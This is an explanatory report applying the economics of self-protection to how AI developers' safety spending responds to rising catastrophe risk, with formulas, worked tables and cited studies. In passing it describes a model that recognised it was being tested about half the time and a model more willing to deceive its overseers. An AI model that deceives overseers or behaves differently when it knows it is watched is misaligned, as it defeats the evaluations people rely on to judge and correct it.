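# How AI developers' safety spending responds when the risk of catastrophe rises

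## What it means for safety spending to respond to risk

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend part of their money, computing power and staff time on preventing those systems from causing a catastrophe, such as a mass killing with a weapon that a model helped to design or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. How much to spend on prevention is a business decision, and economists analyse it with the same tools they use for a factory owner's spending on sprinklers. This report is about how that spending changes when a developer learns that the danger has grown.

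When the risk of catastrophe rises, a developer may spend more on safety, just as a town may build a higher flood wall after learning that its river floods twice as often as it thought. But in sound economic models, the developer may also spend the same amount, spend less, withdraw the system or never build it. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about which danger has grown, who bears the loss, what the developer can afford and what its rivals do.

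### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the money, computing power or staff time a developer spends to make a catastrophe less likely. It includes alignment research (work on getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intended), tests for dangerous abilities, security against theft of the model, and safeguards such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. Delay also counts, because a company that holds a finished model back for two months of testing gives up two months of sales. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* recounts how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests.

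Total safety spending is hard to calculate, and developers publish very little of the data. Anthropic has come closest. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Safety work here covers alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that the share was about 12 percent for the research and development driven by AI systems themselves. Anthropic described both figures as conservative and conceded that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. There is no equivalent figure in dollars. When Anthropic filed to sell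 shares to the public in September, its prospectus gave no figure for safety research and described the returns on safety investment as unclear, as Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

The percentage a laboratory devotes to safety also depends on what the total includes. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a laboratory that starts by giving 50 percent of its computing power to capability research (making models stronger), 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to paying customers. That 5 percent of all computing power is about 9 percent of the computing power used for research, so the laboratory could truthfully report either number. The safety share, meaning the fraction that goes to safety, can also fall while the amount rises, so whether a laboratory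 has "raised" its safety investment depends on which is measured. Computing power in Gan's scenario doubles every six months, so a laboratory that holds its safety share at 5 percent also doubles its safety computing in that time. If the share slipped to 4 percent over those six months, the amount would still have grown by 60 percent.

Gan notes that legitimate safety research can also advance capability, and an outsider looking at how a company uses its chips will struggle to tell the two apart. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A developer that wants to look careful can count the method's whole cost as safety spending.

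### Three ways for risk to rise

Baseline danger, θ, is how dangerous a system would be without the developer's own safety investment. Residual risk, p, is the probability of catastrophe that remains after that investment. People who say "the risk has gone up" may mean any of three things, which call for different responses.

A rise in risk may mean more reducible danger, the kind that the developer's safety spending can reduce. For example, a new model might be more willing to deceive its overseers, but further training can make it less so.

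A rise in risk may mean more fixed danger, which the developer's own safety investment does not reduce. For example, a rival might release a powerful model with weak safeguards, and an accident with that model would bring public anger and harsh rules down on the whole industry. Anthropic warned prospective investors in a filing that an incident involving any frontier AI could hurt its business "even if our own models do not cause such harm", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company added that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, which leaves risks that its own approach may not fully mitigate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

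Or they may mean a larger loss if the catastrophe happens, at an unchanged probability. The developer's decision depends on its private loss, L, which is what the developer itself would lose in a catastrophe. A company whose value has grown from $100 billion to $1 trillion has ten times as much to lose from an accident that destroys it. The second figure is realistic, since CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put Anthropic's expected value above $1 trillion. The harm to the rest of the world can grow without any change in L, and a developer that considers only its own losses would then have no new reason to act.

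A formula from a model of more ordinary accidents puts reducible and fixed danger side by side. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies firms whose chatbots give toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, and explicitly leaves catastrophes out. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b / n^β

where n is the effective number of examples in the model's safety training and β measures how readily the model learns from them. The term with b is the penalty for imperfect training, and it shrinks as n grows. The term a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. If b doubles, one more example saves twice as much as before. If a doubles, the firm is worse off, but one more example saves exactly what it did before on each unit of output.

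### The developer's choice

The same reasoning carries over to catastrophes. Let the developer spend s on safety. It then faces a residual risk p(s, θ), which rises with baseline danger and falls with spending, though each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. If the catastrophe happens, the developer loses L. Its total expected cost is

s + p(s, θ) × L

and the cheapest choice is to keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

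−(∂p/∂s) × L = 1

Here ∂p/∂s is the change in the probability of catastrophe from one more dollar of safety spending, which is negative. In a hypothetical example, a developer stands to lose $20 billion in a catastrophe, and its next $1 million of testing would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The testing reduces the expected loss by $2 million, so it is worth buying. Later, when the easy problems are gone, another $1 million would lower the probability by only 0.005 percentage points. The developer stops there, because the expected loss would fall by $1 million, no more than the testing costs.

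The level of p does not appear in this condition, which explains most of the puzzle. A developer can discover that it is in far more danger than it thought and still have no reason to change its budget, if the next dollar buys the same reduction in risk as before. In the simplest case, more fixed danger therefore leaves spending unchanged. More reducible danger raises spending when it makes the next dollar buy a larger reduction, as it usually does. A larger L also raises spending, because each reduction is worth more.

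Danger can also rise in a way that makes prevention less effective. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra's testers found that it could tell around half the time that it was in a test, which makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Wang and Soni quote Anthropic telling investors that such awareness creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a stronger model is both more dangerous and harder to test, p is higher but each dollar of testing lowers it by less. By the arithmetic above, the testing budget could then shrink. The developer might move the money to other safety work, hold the model back, or do neither.

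Economists call spending that lowers the probability of a loss self-protection, and spending that lowers the size of the loss self-insurance. Both terms come from Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). In a flood example from Ceci and Cretarola's *Self-Protection and Self-Insurance for General Risk Models via a BSDE Approach* (2025), reinforcing a levee is self-protection, and keeping people and property out of the flood zone is self-insurance. For an AI developer, alignment research would be self-protection, and a rehearsed plan for shutting down a misbehaving system before the damage spreads would be self-insurance.

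The two kinds of spending can react differently to the same change. According to Ceci and Cretarola's summary, Ehrlich and Becker found that when market insurance becomes more expensive, people do more to limit the size of a loss but may do less to prevent it. In a later model with a different measure of risk, prevention did not fall. Each kind of spending can also weaken the motive for the other. Anything that makes L smaller lowers the value of each reduction in p, so a developer that would lose less in a catastrophe has less reason to prevent one. Self-insurance does little against an irreversible loss of control, so the theory of AI safety spending is mostly about self-protection.

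A risk-neutral developer cares only about the average outcome, so it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion the same as a certain loss of $10 million. The stopping rule above assumes that the developer is risk-neutral.

A risk-averse developer accepts a lower average outcome to avoid bad ones, as a household does when it pays more for fire insurance than it expects to get back. Dionne and Eeckhoudt found that stronger risk aversion does not always lead to more prevention (cited in Georgescu and Lucia Casademunt, 2017, *Optimal prevention with possibilistic and mixed background risk*).

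Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they have invested, so any harm beyond the company's assets falls on other people. A developer that could not pay for all the harm it causes is judgment-proof, and its L may be a small fraction of the damage.

In an equilibrium, each developer makes its best choice given what the others are doing. When the risk of catastrophe rises, each developer responds to the risk and to the others' responses, so competing developers may settle on a level of safety spending that a developer without competitors would not have chosen.

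The standard model of prevention covers risk-neutral and risk-averse decision-makers alike. In the version that Georgescu and Lucia Casademunt set out, someone spends e today to lower the probability p(e) of losing l tomorrow. Wealth is w₁ today and w₂ tomorrow, and the functions u and v turn wealth into satisfaction on each day. The best e satisfies

u′(w₁ − e) = p′(e) × [v(w₂ − l) − v(w₂)]

The left side is the satisfaction that the last dollar would have bought today. The right side is the reduction in probability that the dollar buys, multiplied by the satisfaction that the loss would destroy. If every dollar always brings the same satisfaction, u and v drop out, leaving the earlier rule that the last dollar must save one dollar of expected loss.

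### Spending and residual risk

A rise in safety spending does not show that a system has become safer. Suppose every $100 million of safety work halves the probability of catastrophe (again an invented figure). A developer spends $100 million on a system with a baseline danger of 4 percent, which brings the residual risk down to 2 percent. It then spends $200 million on a successor with a baseline danger of 12 percent, which leaves a residual risk of 3 percent. Spending has doubled, but residual risk has risen by half. Spending and residual risk can also both fall if safety methods become cheap enough.

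Gan's scenario has the same feature on a larger scale. The laboratory doubles its safety computing every six months, but at full speed the probability of catastrophe over the scenario's 18 months is still 75 percent. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as a judgment about risk without claiming to have estimated it.

Models that track risk over months usually use a hazard, the probability that the catastrophe strikes in a particular month if it has not struck before. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper of Gan's, converts a hazard that adds up to 0.12 over a year into a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Part of the hazard comes from having an AI model of a given strength in use, and it accumulates month by month. Another part comes from each step to a stronger AI model, however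 fast the developer takes it. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each step, but it also exposes people for longer to the AI models already in use. Delay is therefore a form of safety investment that can raise the overall risk in some conditions.

How a developer's safety spending responds to risk doesn't show whether it spends enough. A developer could raise its spending each time the danger grew and still spend too little at every level of danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts said safety research should get more or much more priority. The paper treats this as a sign of systemic underinvestment, which may well be right.

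### How much evidence there is

Most work on this question is theoretical. Its conclusions follow from its assumptions, so disagreements tend to be about whether the assumptions fit AI developers. Some economists attach numbers to their models, but as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* concedes, nobody has measured the most important one, which is how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Laboratory experiments show how people choose between prevention and profit, or between caution and speed, when the stakes are small. Records from other hazardous industries cover real firms and real accidents, though hardly any of those accidents could have harmed everyone at once. Developers have also published rules and statements about what they will do when risk rises, and since 2025 there have been a few occasions to compare what they did with what they said.

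Direct measurements of spending are by far the scarcest evidence. Anthropic's 6 percent figure covers one company in one week. Detecting a response would require measurements from before and after a change in danger, and a record of how dangerous the developer believed its systems were at each point. Business Today reported that Anthropic has suggested other laboratories regularly publish comparable figures. Even regular figures would need careful interpretation. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. A higher safety share could then reflect an agreement with rivals as easily as a new estimate of the danger.

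## One developer that cares only about the average outcome

The simplest developer to analyse has no competitors, cares only about its average outcome, and has already decided which systems to release and when. It chooses only its safety spending, s, to minimise its total expected cost, s + p(s, θ) × L.

The simple case of a developer that cares only about the average outcome comes first because it isolates the feature of safety work that determines whether spending rises or falls with danger. Real developers may dislike risk, or may respond to danger by releasing less, and either can change the answer.

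Economists know this problem best from computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect information such as a customer list. They measured danger by vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more. They showed that the best budget can either rise or fall as vulnerability increases. They excluded catastrophic losses because they thought risk neutrality was unrealistic when so much is at stake. Applying their results to an AI catastrophe therefore takes the model beyond the range they intended.

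### What decides the direction

The developer's stopping condition is still −(∂p/∂s) × L = 1. If θ then rises slightly, s has to move until the condition holds again. Differentiating the condition with respect to θ gives

ds/dθ = −(∂²p/∂s∂θ) / (∂²p/∂s²)

The denominator is positive because safety spending has diminishing returns, so the sign of the numerator determines whether spending rises or falls. The numerator, −∂²p/∂s∂θ, measures how a rise in danger changes the amount of risk that the next dollar of safety spending removes. Spending rises if that amount increases, falls if it decreases, and stays the same if it doesn't change. L does not appear in the formula, but it matters indirectly because it determines how much the developer was already spending.

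The formula assumes that spending can change by small amounts, but a developer may have to choose between hiring a whole security team and hiring nobody. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) proved that spending still never falls in such cases if greater vulnerability makes extra spending more effective at every level of spending.

### When safety work removes a share of the danger

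Suppose that p = θe^(−s/5) and L = 80, with money in billions of dollars. The numbers are invented, but the form is common. Each additional $3.5 billion or so of safety spending halves the risk, whatever the initial danger. Ceci and Cretarola similarly let prevention multiply the rate of losses by a factor between zero and one. Layered defences can also produce this form. In Lelarge's example, an attack must get past several independent protections, so its chance of success is the product of its chances of getting past each one.

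The stopping condition becomes 16θe^(−s/5) = 1, which gives s = 5 ln(16θ) when that number is positive. Otherwise the developer spends nothing.

| Baseline danger | Best safety spending ($ billion) | Residual risk | Spending plus expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5% | 4.00 |
| 6.25% | 0 | 6.25% | 5.00 |
| 10% | 2.35 | 6.25% | 7.35 |
| 20% | 5.82 | 6.25% | 10.82 |
| 40% | 9.28 | 6.25% | 14.28 |

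At a baseline danger of 5 percent, the developer expects to lose $4 billion but spends nothing on safety, because the first dollar of safety work would reduce that expected loss by only 80 cents. The first dollar pays for itself only once baseline danger reaches 6.25 percent.

Gordon and Loeb note that this region of no spending is wider when there are fixed costs, which a firm must pay before any protection begins. Li, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Self-protection and insurance demand with convex premium principles*, assume instead that the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, so a developer always makes some effort. Their assumption is probably more accurate for the cheapest precautions. Zero spending makes most sense under Gordon and Loeb's interpretation, in which it means spending nothing beyond the protection already in place.

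Above the threshold, residual risk is 6.25 percent however dangerous the system was to begin with. The value of the next dollar of safety spending depends only on how much risk remains, so the developer spends until the risk falls to 6.25 percent. When baseline risk rises from 10 to 40 percent, the developer spends almost four times as much, but the public is no safer. The residual risk is also slightly higher than with the 5 percent system, on which the developer spends nothing.

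The Netherlands faced a similar problem after the flood of February 1953, which killed over 1,800 people. Van Dantzig (1956) sought the best height for the dikes in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*. In TU Delft's *Optimization Example* of his method, the chance that the water rises above a height h is e^(−(h − A)/B), where A and B describe the water levels on the coast. If the sea rises by a metre, so does A. If every metre of dike costs the same, the cheapest response is to build the dikes a metre higher, which costs money but leaves the chance of a flood unchanged.

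A larger loss, by contrast, does lower the residual risk. If L doubles to 160 in the AI example, the developer spends until the residual risk is only 3.125 percent. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) similarly argues that the probability of flooding has to decline when economic growth raises the damage a flood would do. Dutch legal standards follow a similar pattern. According to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, they range from 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 in the most densely populated areas of the west.

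Residual risk stays exactly constant only under the exponential formula. In one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, returns diminish faster, with each dollar removing a smaller share of the remaining risk than the one before. In their example, which has a potential loss of $400,000, the best spending rises from about $41,000 to $100,000 as vulnerability rises from 50 to 100 percent, but the probability that an attack succeeds also rises, from 35 to 50 percent. With proportional danger, residual risk would fall only if each further dollar removed a larger share of the remaining risk.

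Lelarge proved that if each dollar spent on safety removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it, a risk-neutral firm never spends more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing. In the table, a developer facing 20 percent baseline danger would expect to lose $16 billion without safety spending, and it spends 36 percent of that amount.

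### Danger that the spending does not reach

If we add a fixed danger f, the risk becomes p = θe^(−s/5) + f. Because f does not change with s, it drops out of the stopping condition. For the developer with 20 percent baseline danger, a rival's careless release that adds 10 percentage points would raise residual risk from 6.25 to 16.25 percent and expected loss by $8 billion, but the developer would still spend $5.82 billion on safety.

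Adding the two probabilities is a simplification, since the developer can lose its $80 billion only once. If the rival's accident is independent of the developer's own and would also cost the developer $80 billion, there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival will destroy what the developer's precautions protect. The developer's best spending then falls slightly, to $5.29 billion.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much of its income a whole society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, when spending can remove only part of that risk. Because he considers a whole society, his answers are far larger than any company's would be. In his main scenario, the risk is 1 percent without any spending. The best spending is 5.9 percent of GDP a year if society can eliminate at most a fifth of that risk, and 20.8 percent if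 it can eliminate up to four fifths. For the same initial risk, then, the best spending is three and a half times as large when society can eliminate more of it.

His results also show that a more realistic model comes fairly close to the constant residual risk in the table above. When half the risk is reducible, raising the total from 0.5 to 2 percent raises the best spending from 8.3 to 23.2 percent of GDP. The remaining risk rises from 0.39 to 1.20 percent, but most of that is the half that spending can't reduce. The reducible risk that remains rises only from 0.14 to 0.20 percent, because each further dollar matters more to people who have already given up a fifth of their income.

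### Problems that become too hard

Danger can also grow because the safety problem gets harder. Suppose that p = e^(−s/θ) and L = 100. Here θ is how many billions of dollars the developer must spend to cut the risk to 37 percent of its starting level, so a higher θ means a harder problem. The formula makes catastrophe certain if the developer spends nothing, which is extreme. But a starting risk of 20 percent and a loss of $500 billion would lead to the same spending, because the starting risk and the loss affect spending only through their product.

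The best spending is s = θ ln(100/θ), and the residual risk is θ/100.

| Difficulty (θ) | Best safety spending ($ billion) | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.0 | 10% |
| 20 | 32.2 | 20% |
| 36.8 | 36.8 | 36.8% |
| 80 | 17.9 | 80% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% |

As safety becomes harder to achieve, the developer's spending on it rises, peaks and then falls to zero, because the difficulty has two opposite effects on the value of spending another dollar. More risk remains at any given level of spending, so there is more for the dollar to remove, but the dollar removes a smaller share of it.

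At a difficulty of 10, the developer spends $23 billion, which leaves a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If difficulty doubles and spending stays the same, the risk rises to 32 percent. Another $1 billion would then cut the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, which is worth $1.6 billion, so the developer spends more. At a difficulty of 80, a developer still spending the peak amount of $36.8 billion would face a 63 percent risk, but another $1 billion would cut it by only 0.8 points. That is worth $0.8 billion, so the developer is better off spending less. At a difficulty of 100, even the first dollar of safety spending barely breaks even.

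So the developer spends nothing on safety for the most dangerous system in the table, even if it is well aware of the danger, because spending would reduce the risk too little to be worthwhile. This result depends heavily on the release plan being fixed, since a developer facing certain catastrophe would normally ask whether to release the system at all.

Gordon and Loeb found the same rise and fall in spending with a different formula. With a potential loss of $400,000, the firm in their example spends nothing on security if vulnerability is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent. They also describe a firm trying to sell a business unit, where so many people may know about the sale that monitoring them all would cost more than the secret is worth.

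Jones finds no-spending regions at both ends too. In his main scenario, spending drops to zero if the risk is a tenth as large or if safety work is a fifth as effective. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best spending was zero in about a third of them. As Stanford GSB (2026) put it, in those cases either the risk is negligible or the efforts would be ineffective. A developer that spends nothing on safety could therefore believe either.

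### Which case fits which kind of safety work

In computer security, how spending should respond to greater danger depends on whether the danger comes from more attacks or weaker defences. More attacks raise the expected loss in proportion, so in Gordon and Loeb's model they never lower the optimal level of spending. Attacks also tend to come in bursts. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) let a firm adjust its spending after each attack, when another is more likely, and found that this worked better than a fixed plan.

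Weaker defences can push spending either way, especially if attackers choose their targets. When *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added a rational attacker to the model, the defender's best spending could jump from "all in" to "none" as vulnerability changed. The hump has some empirical support, though the claim comes from an interested party. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, where Gordon and Loeb worked, said in 2007 that empirical tests had "at least partially confirmed" their model.

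A more capable AI model can also raise the loss from a breach. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026), a business gives more capable AI systems broader access to its data and operations, so an intruder can do more damage through them. If the business keeps its use of AI fixed, Choi's formula implies that its optimal security spending rises with capability once the possible loss is large enough to justify any spending.

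The assumption of proportional danger probably fits safeguards against misuse when the danger grows because more people try to misuse a model. A filter that blocks nine in ten harmful requests blocks twice as many when the number of requests doubles. The assumption fits less well if one trick gets past every filter, since the layers are then no longer independent. And if a refused user can get the same help from another company's model, better filters don't reduce that part of the danger.

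Alignment is the hardest problem to classify. If stronger models misbehave more often but for familiar reasons, the same training should remove about the same share of the misbehaviour. But if they also become better at recognising tests, as OpenAI's Astra did, each dollar of testing may find fewer faults, and spending may follow the hump-shaped pattern, rising with danger at first and then falling. Rising budgets would not show which case applies, because spending rises at first in the hump-shaped case too.

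A developer could learn more by applying the same extra safety work to successive models and counting failures before and after. Suppose that $10 million of training reduces an older model's failures from 10 to 5 per thousand trials, and a newer model's from 20 to 10. The training removes half the failures each time, as proportional danger predicts. If the newer model's failures fell only from 20 to 18, the same money would prevent two failures instead of five, and the developer would have reason to spend less on that kind of training. If they fell from 20 to 13, the training would remove 35 percent of failures rather than 50, but it would prevent seven instead of five, so spending should still rise. Whether spending should rise or fall depends on the number of failures prevented, even when a drop in the share removed shows that the problem is getting harder.

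A developer can make such a comparison for faults that appear often enough to count. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so the developer would have to assume that whatever reduces common failures reduces catastrophes about as well.

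## What changes when the developer is averse to risk

A risk-neutral developer values a dollar the same whether it has $100 billion left or $1 billion. A risk-averse developer values a dollar more when it has fewer left. Risk aversion therefore makes preventing a catastrophe more valuable, but it also makes safety spending a greater sacrifice, because the developer will miss that money more if the catastrophe happens anyway.

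### Two effects of greater danger

Let W be the developer's assets before it spends anything on safety, and let the function u turn its final assets into satisfaction, or utility. The developer chooses s to maximise its expected utility:

p × u(W − s − L) + (1 − p) × u(W − s)

Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, traces this model to Ehrlich and Becker. The developer pays s whether or not the catastrophe happens.

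Let B be the utility that a catastrophe would destroy, u(W − s) − u(W − s − L). Let m₁ be the utility of one more dollar after a catastrophe, and m₀ the utility of one more dollar without a catastrophe. The developer keeps spending until

−(∂p/∂s) × B = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

The left side is the benefit of the last dollar of safety work. The right side is its cost, which is the average utility of the dollar the developer gives up. If θ then rises slightly, spending moves in the direction given by the sign of

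−(∂²p/∂s∂θ) × B − (∂p/∂θ) × (m₁ − m₀)

The part with B is the productivity effect, which is how greater danger changes the amount of risk the next dollar removes. The part with m₁ − m₀ is the cost effect. When a catastrophe is more likely, the developer is more likely to badly need the dollar it has just spent. For a risk-averse developer, m₁ is larger than m₀, so the cost effect always pushes spending down. The effect is zero for a risk-neutral developer, and it pushes spending up for a risk-loving one, which values a dollar more when it is already rich.

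With proportional danger, the productivity effect always wins. Suppose that p = θg(s), where g is the share of the danger that safety work leaves in place, and g′ is the change in that share from one more dollar. The two effects add up to

−g′ × B − g × (m₁ − m₀)

Dividing the stopping condition by θ and rearranging gives −g′ × B = g × (m₁ − m₀) + m₀/θ. The sum is therefore m₀/θ, which is positive whenever the developer prefers more money to less. So a developer that already spends on safety will spend more when proportional danger grows, whatever its attitude to risk.

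Fixed danger doesn't change what the next dollar of safety spending achieves, so it has no productivity effect and only the cost effect remains. When fixed danger rises, a risk-averse developer spends less on safety, a risk-neutral developer spends the same, and a risk-loving developer spends more.

If greater danger makes safety work less productive, as when a model learns to recognise its tests, both effects reduce a risk-averse developer's safety spending, so it certainly falls.

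### An example with logarithmic utility

Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and would lose $80 billion in a catastrophe. Its utility is the logarithm of its assets, so halving its assets lowers its utility by the same amount however rich it was. The probability of catastrophe is f + 0.2e^(−s/5), where f is the fixed danger. Apart from its attitude to risk, this is the developer with 20 percent baseline danger from the risk-neutral analysis. The risk-loving developer in the table has utility equal to the square of its assets.

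| Fixed danger (percentage points) | Risk-averse spending ($ billion) | Risk-neutral spending ($ billion) | Risk-loving spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 4.5 |

Without fixed danger, the risk-averse developer spends $9.2 billion on safety, which would leave it $10.8 billion after a catastrophe or $90.8 billion without one. A dollar would be worth more than eight times as much to it after a catastrophe, but the chance of a catastrophe is only 3.2 percent. Suppose a careless rival raises that chance by 20 percentage points, to 23.2 percent. The expected utility the developer gives up by spending its last safety dollar more than doubles, while the benefit of that dollar is unchanged, so the developer cuts its safety budget to $5.3 billion.

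The rival's systems add 20 points to the public's risk, and the developer responds with a smaller safety budget, which adds nearly 4 more.

Reducible danger has the opposite effect. If it doubles from 20 to 40 percent with no fixed danger, the risk-averse developer raises its spending from $9.2 billion to $12.8 billion. The residual risk is about 3 percent in both cases.

A larger private loss makes a risk-neutral developer spend more, but a risk-averse developer may spend more or less. If the loss in the example grows from $80 billion to $85 billion, spending rises from $9.2 billion to about $9.8 billion. If it grows to $90 billion, spending falls to $8.0 billion, because the developer would have almost nothing left after a catastrophe and so keeps more of its cash. *Increasing Risk and Self-Protection Activities* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1985) examines a related case, in which risk increases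 but the decision-maker is compensated for it. It finds that the effect on prevention is unpredictable without further conditions, and that counterintuitive results are easy to produce.

Safety spending also depends on the developer's wealth. If its assets double to $200 billion while the possible loss stays at $80 billion, it can bear the loss more easily, and its safety spending falls to $6.9 billion. If the loss doubles as well, spending rises to $12.9 billion. The second case better fits an AI developer whose value depends on public trust in its models, because a higher valuation also gives it more to lose. Peter makes a similar point about households, which plausibly buy more safety as they grow richer once the model accounts for how much more they have to protect.

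### Whether more risk-averse developers spend more

How a risk-averse developer's safety spending responds to danger is a separate question from whether it spends more than a less risk-averse developer. In the table, the risk-averse developer spends $3.4 billion more than the risk-neutral one when there is no fixed danger, but half a billion dollars less when there are 20 points of fixed danger.

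Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that this ambiguity is general. Greater risk aversion always leads to more self-insurance, which limits the size of a loss, but not necessarily to more self-protection, or prevention, because spending on prevention makes the worst outcome worse. A developer that spends $9 billion on safety and has the catastrophe anyway ends up $9 billion poorer than if it had spent nothing.

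According to Peter, Briys and Schlesinger found in 1990 that self-protection spreads out the possible outcomes at the low end and squeezes them together at the high end. A risk-averse person dislikes the spreading but likes the squeezing.

Peter illustrates this with someone who has 200 and faces a 65 percent chance of losing 100. The person can pay 30 to cut that chance to 35 percent. The average outcome is 135 either way, and the variance, a standard measure of spread, is also unchanged. But the possible outcomes are 100 or 200 without the payment, and 70 or 170 with it. Someone with logarithmic utility would value the gamble at about 127 without protection and about 125 with it, and so would turn the protection down.

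That refusal comes from prudence, not risk aversion alone, since some risk-averse people are indifferent between two gambles with the same average and variance. In economics, prudence means a positive third derivative of the utility function. According to *Risk Apportionment* (Eeckhoudt, Laeven and Schlesinger, 2017), Kimball coined the term in 1990 for the trait that makes people save more when their future income is uncertain. A prudent person prefers to combine good with bad, so if they must face an extra gamble, they would rather face it when they are rich. Prevention does the opposite, because it takes money away in the state where the person is already poorest.

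Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005), in *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, concluded that prudence and prevention "tend to be opponents rather than allies". In Peter's summary, the result depends on the probability of loss that a risk-neutral person would leave in place. If that probability is exactly one half, every prudent person spends less on prevention than the risk-neutral person. If it is below one half, risk aversion encourages prevention and prudence discourages it.

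The risk-neutral developer in the table leaves a 6.25 percent risk of catastrophe when there is no fixed danger and a 26.25 percent risk when fixed danger is 20 points. Both risks are below one half, so risk aversion should raise spending in each case. A developer with quadratic utility, who is risk-averse but not prudent, would spend more than $5.8 billion in both cases. Logarithmic utility adds prudence, which at 20 points of fixed danger lowers spending by more than risk aversion raises it.

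Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, gave a condition that is easier to check. A person spends more on prevention than a risk-neutral person would if their prudence is positive, declines with wealth and stays below a threshold that does not depend on their utility function. The threshold depends on how prevention changes the variance of the loss and how lopsided the losses are.

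These thresholds are hard to apply to a real company because the probability of loss depends on what the company has already spent and on the period it covers. A 5 percent annual chance of catastrophe is far below one half, but it compounds to about 51 percent over 14 years. Peter also reports an impossibility result by Sweeney and Beard, who found that no two people can be ranked by caution in general, because each would spend more than the other on some kind of prevention. An outsider therefore can't infer from safety budgets alone that one AI company is more risk-averse than another, even if both face the same danger.

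### Paying now for a loss later

So far the developer has paid for safety out of the same assets that would absorb the loss. *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model* (Menegatti, 2009) models a person who pays for prevention in one period and may suffer the loss in the next. Prudence then encourages prevention, because a prudent person wants more wealth in the period that contains the risk, and prevention paid for earlier raises expected wealth in that period. In the one-period model, paying for prevention uses up some of that wealth.

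Peter notes that the reversal also requires the risk-neutral person to have as much to spend today as they expect to have tomorrow, and the probability of loss to be at most one half.

The same change in timing removes the effect of fixed danger. In the two-period stopping condition from the start of the report, the cost of safety is the utility of a dollar today, which does not depend on the probability of catastrophe tomorrow. A risk-averse developer that cannot move money between periods would therefore spend the same amount on safety if a rival became more dangerous.

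But companies can usually move money between periods. When Peter extended Menegatti's model to let people save and borrow, the one-period results returned. A prudent person responds to risk by saving, which leaves less money for prevention today and makes the loss less painful tomorrow. Fixed danger also affects prevention through saving. When a rival becomes more dangerous, a risk-averse developer saves more and spends less on safety.

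An AI developer that spends every dollar it raises within the year is closer to Menegatti's case. A developer that keeps a large reserve is closer to Peter's and has more reason to cut safety spending when fixed danger grows.

Safety spending also depends on uncertainty about the rest of the business. In the two-period model without saving, Georgescu and Lucia Casademunt found that a prudent decision-maker spends less on prevention if the uncertainty affects today's wealth, and more if it affects tomorrow's. They represented uncertainty with fuzzy numbers, which express vague quantities without ordinary probabilities, but the same argument works for ordinary random risks. A developer unsure whether this year's fundraising will succeed would spend less on safety, while one unsure about next year's revenue would spend more, because a catastrophe could coincide with a bad year. If both are uncertain,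 safety spending could rise or fall.

### Unknown probabilities

All these models assume that the developer knows its probability of catastrophe. But informed people give very different estimates for advanced AI, and a developer may dislike that uncertainty in itself. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on a known 50 percent chance than on one that is equally likely to be 25 or 75 percent, even though the average is the same.

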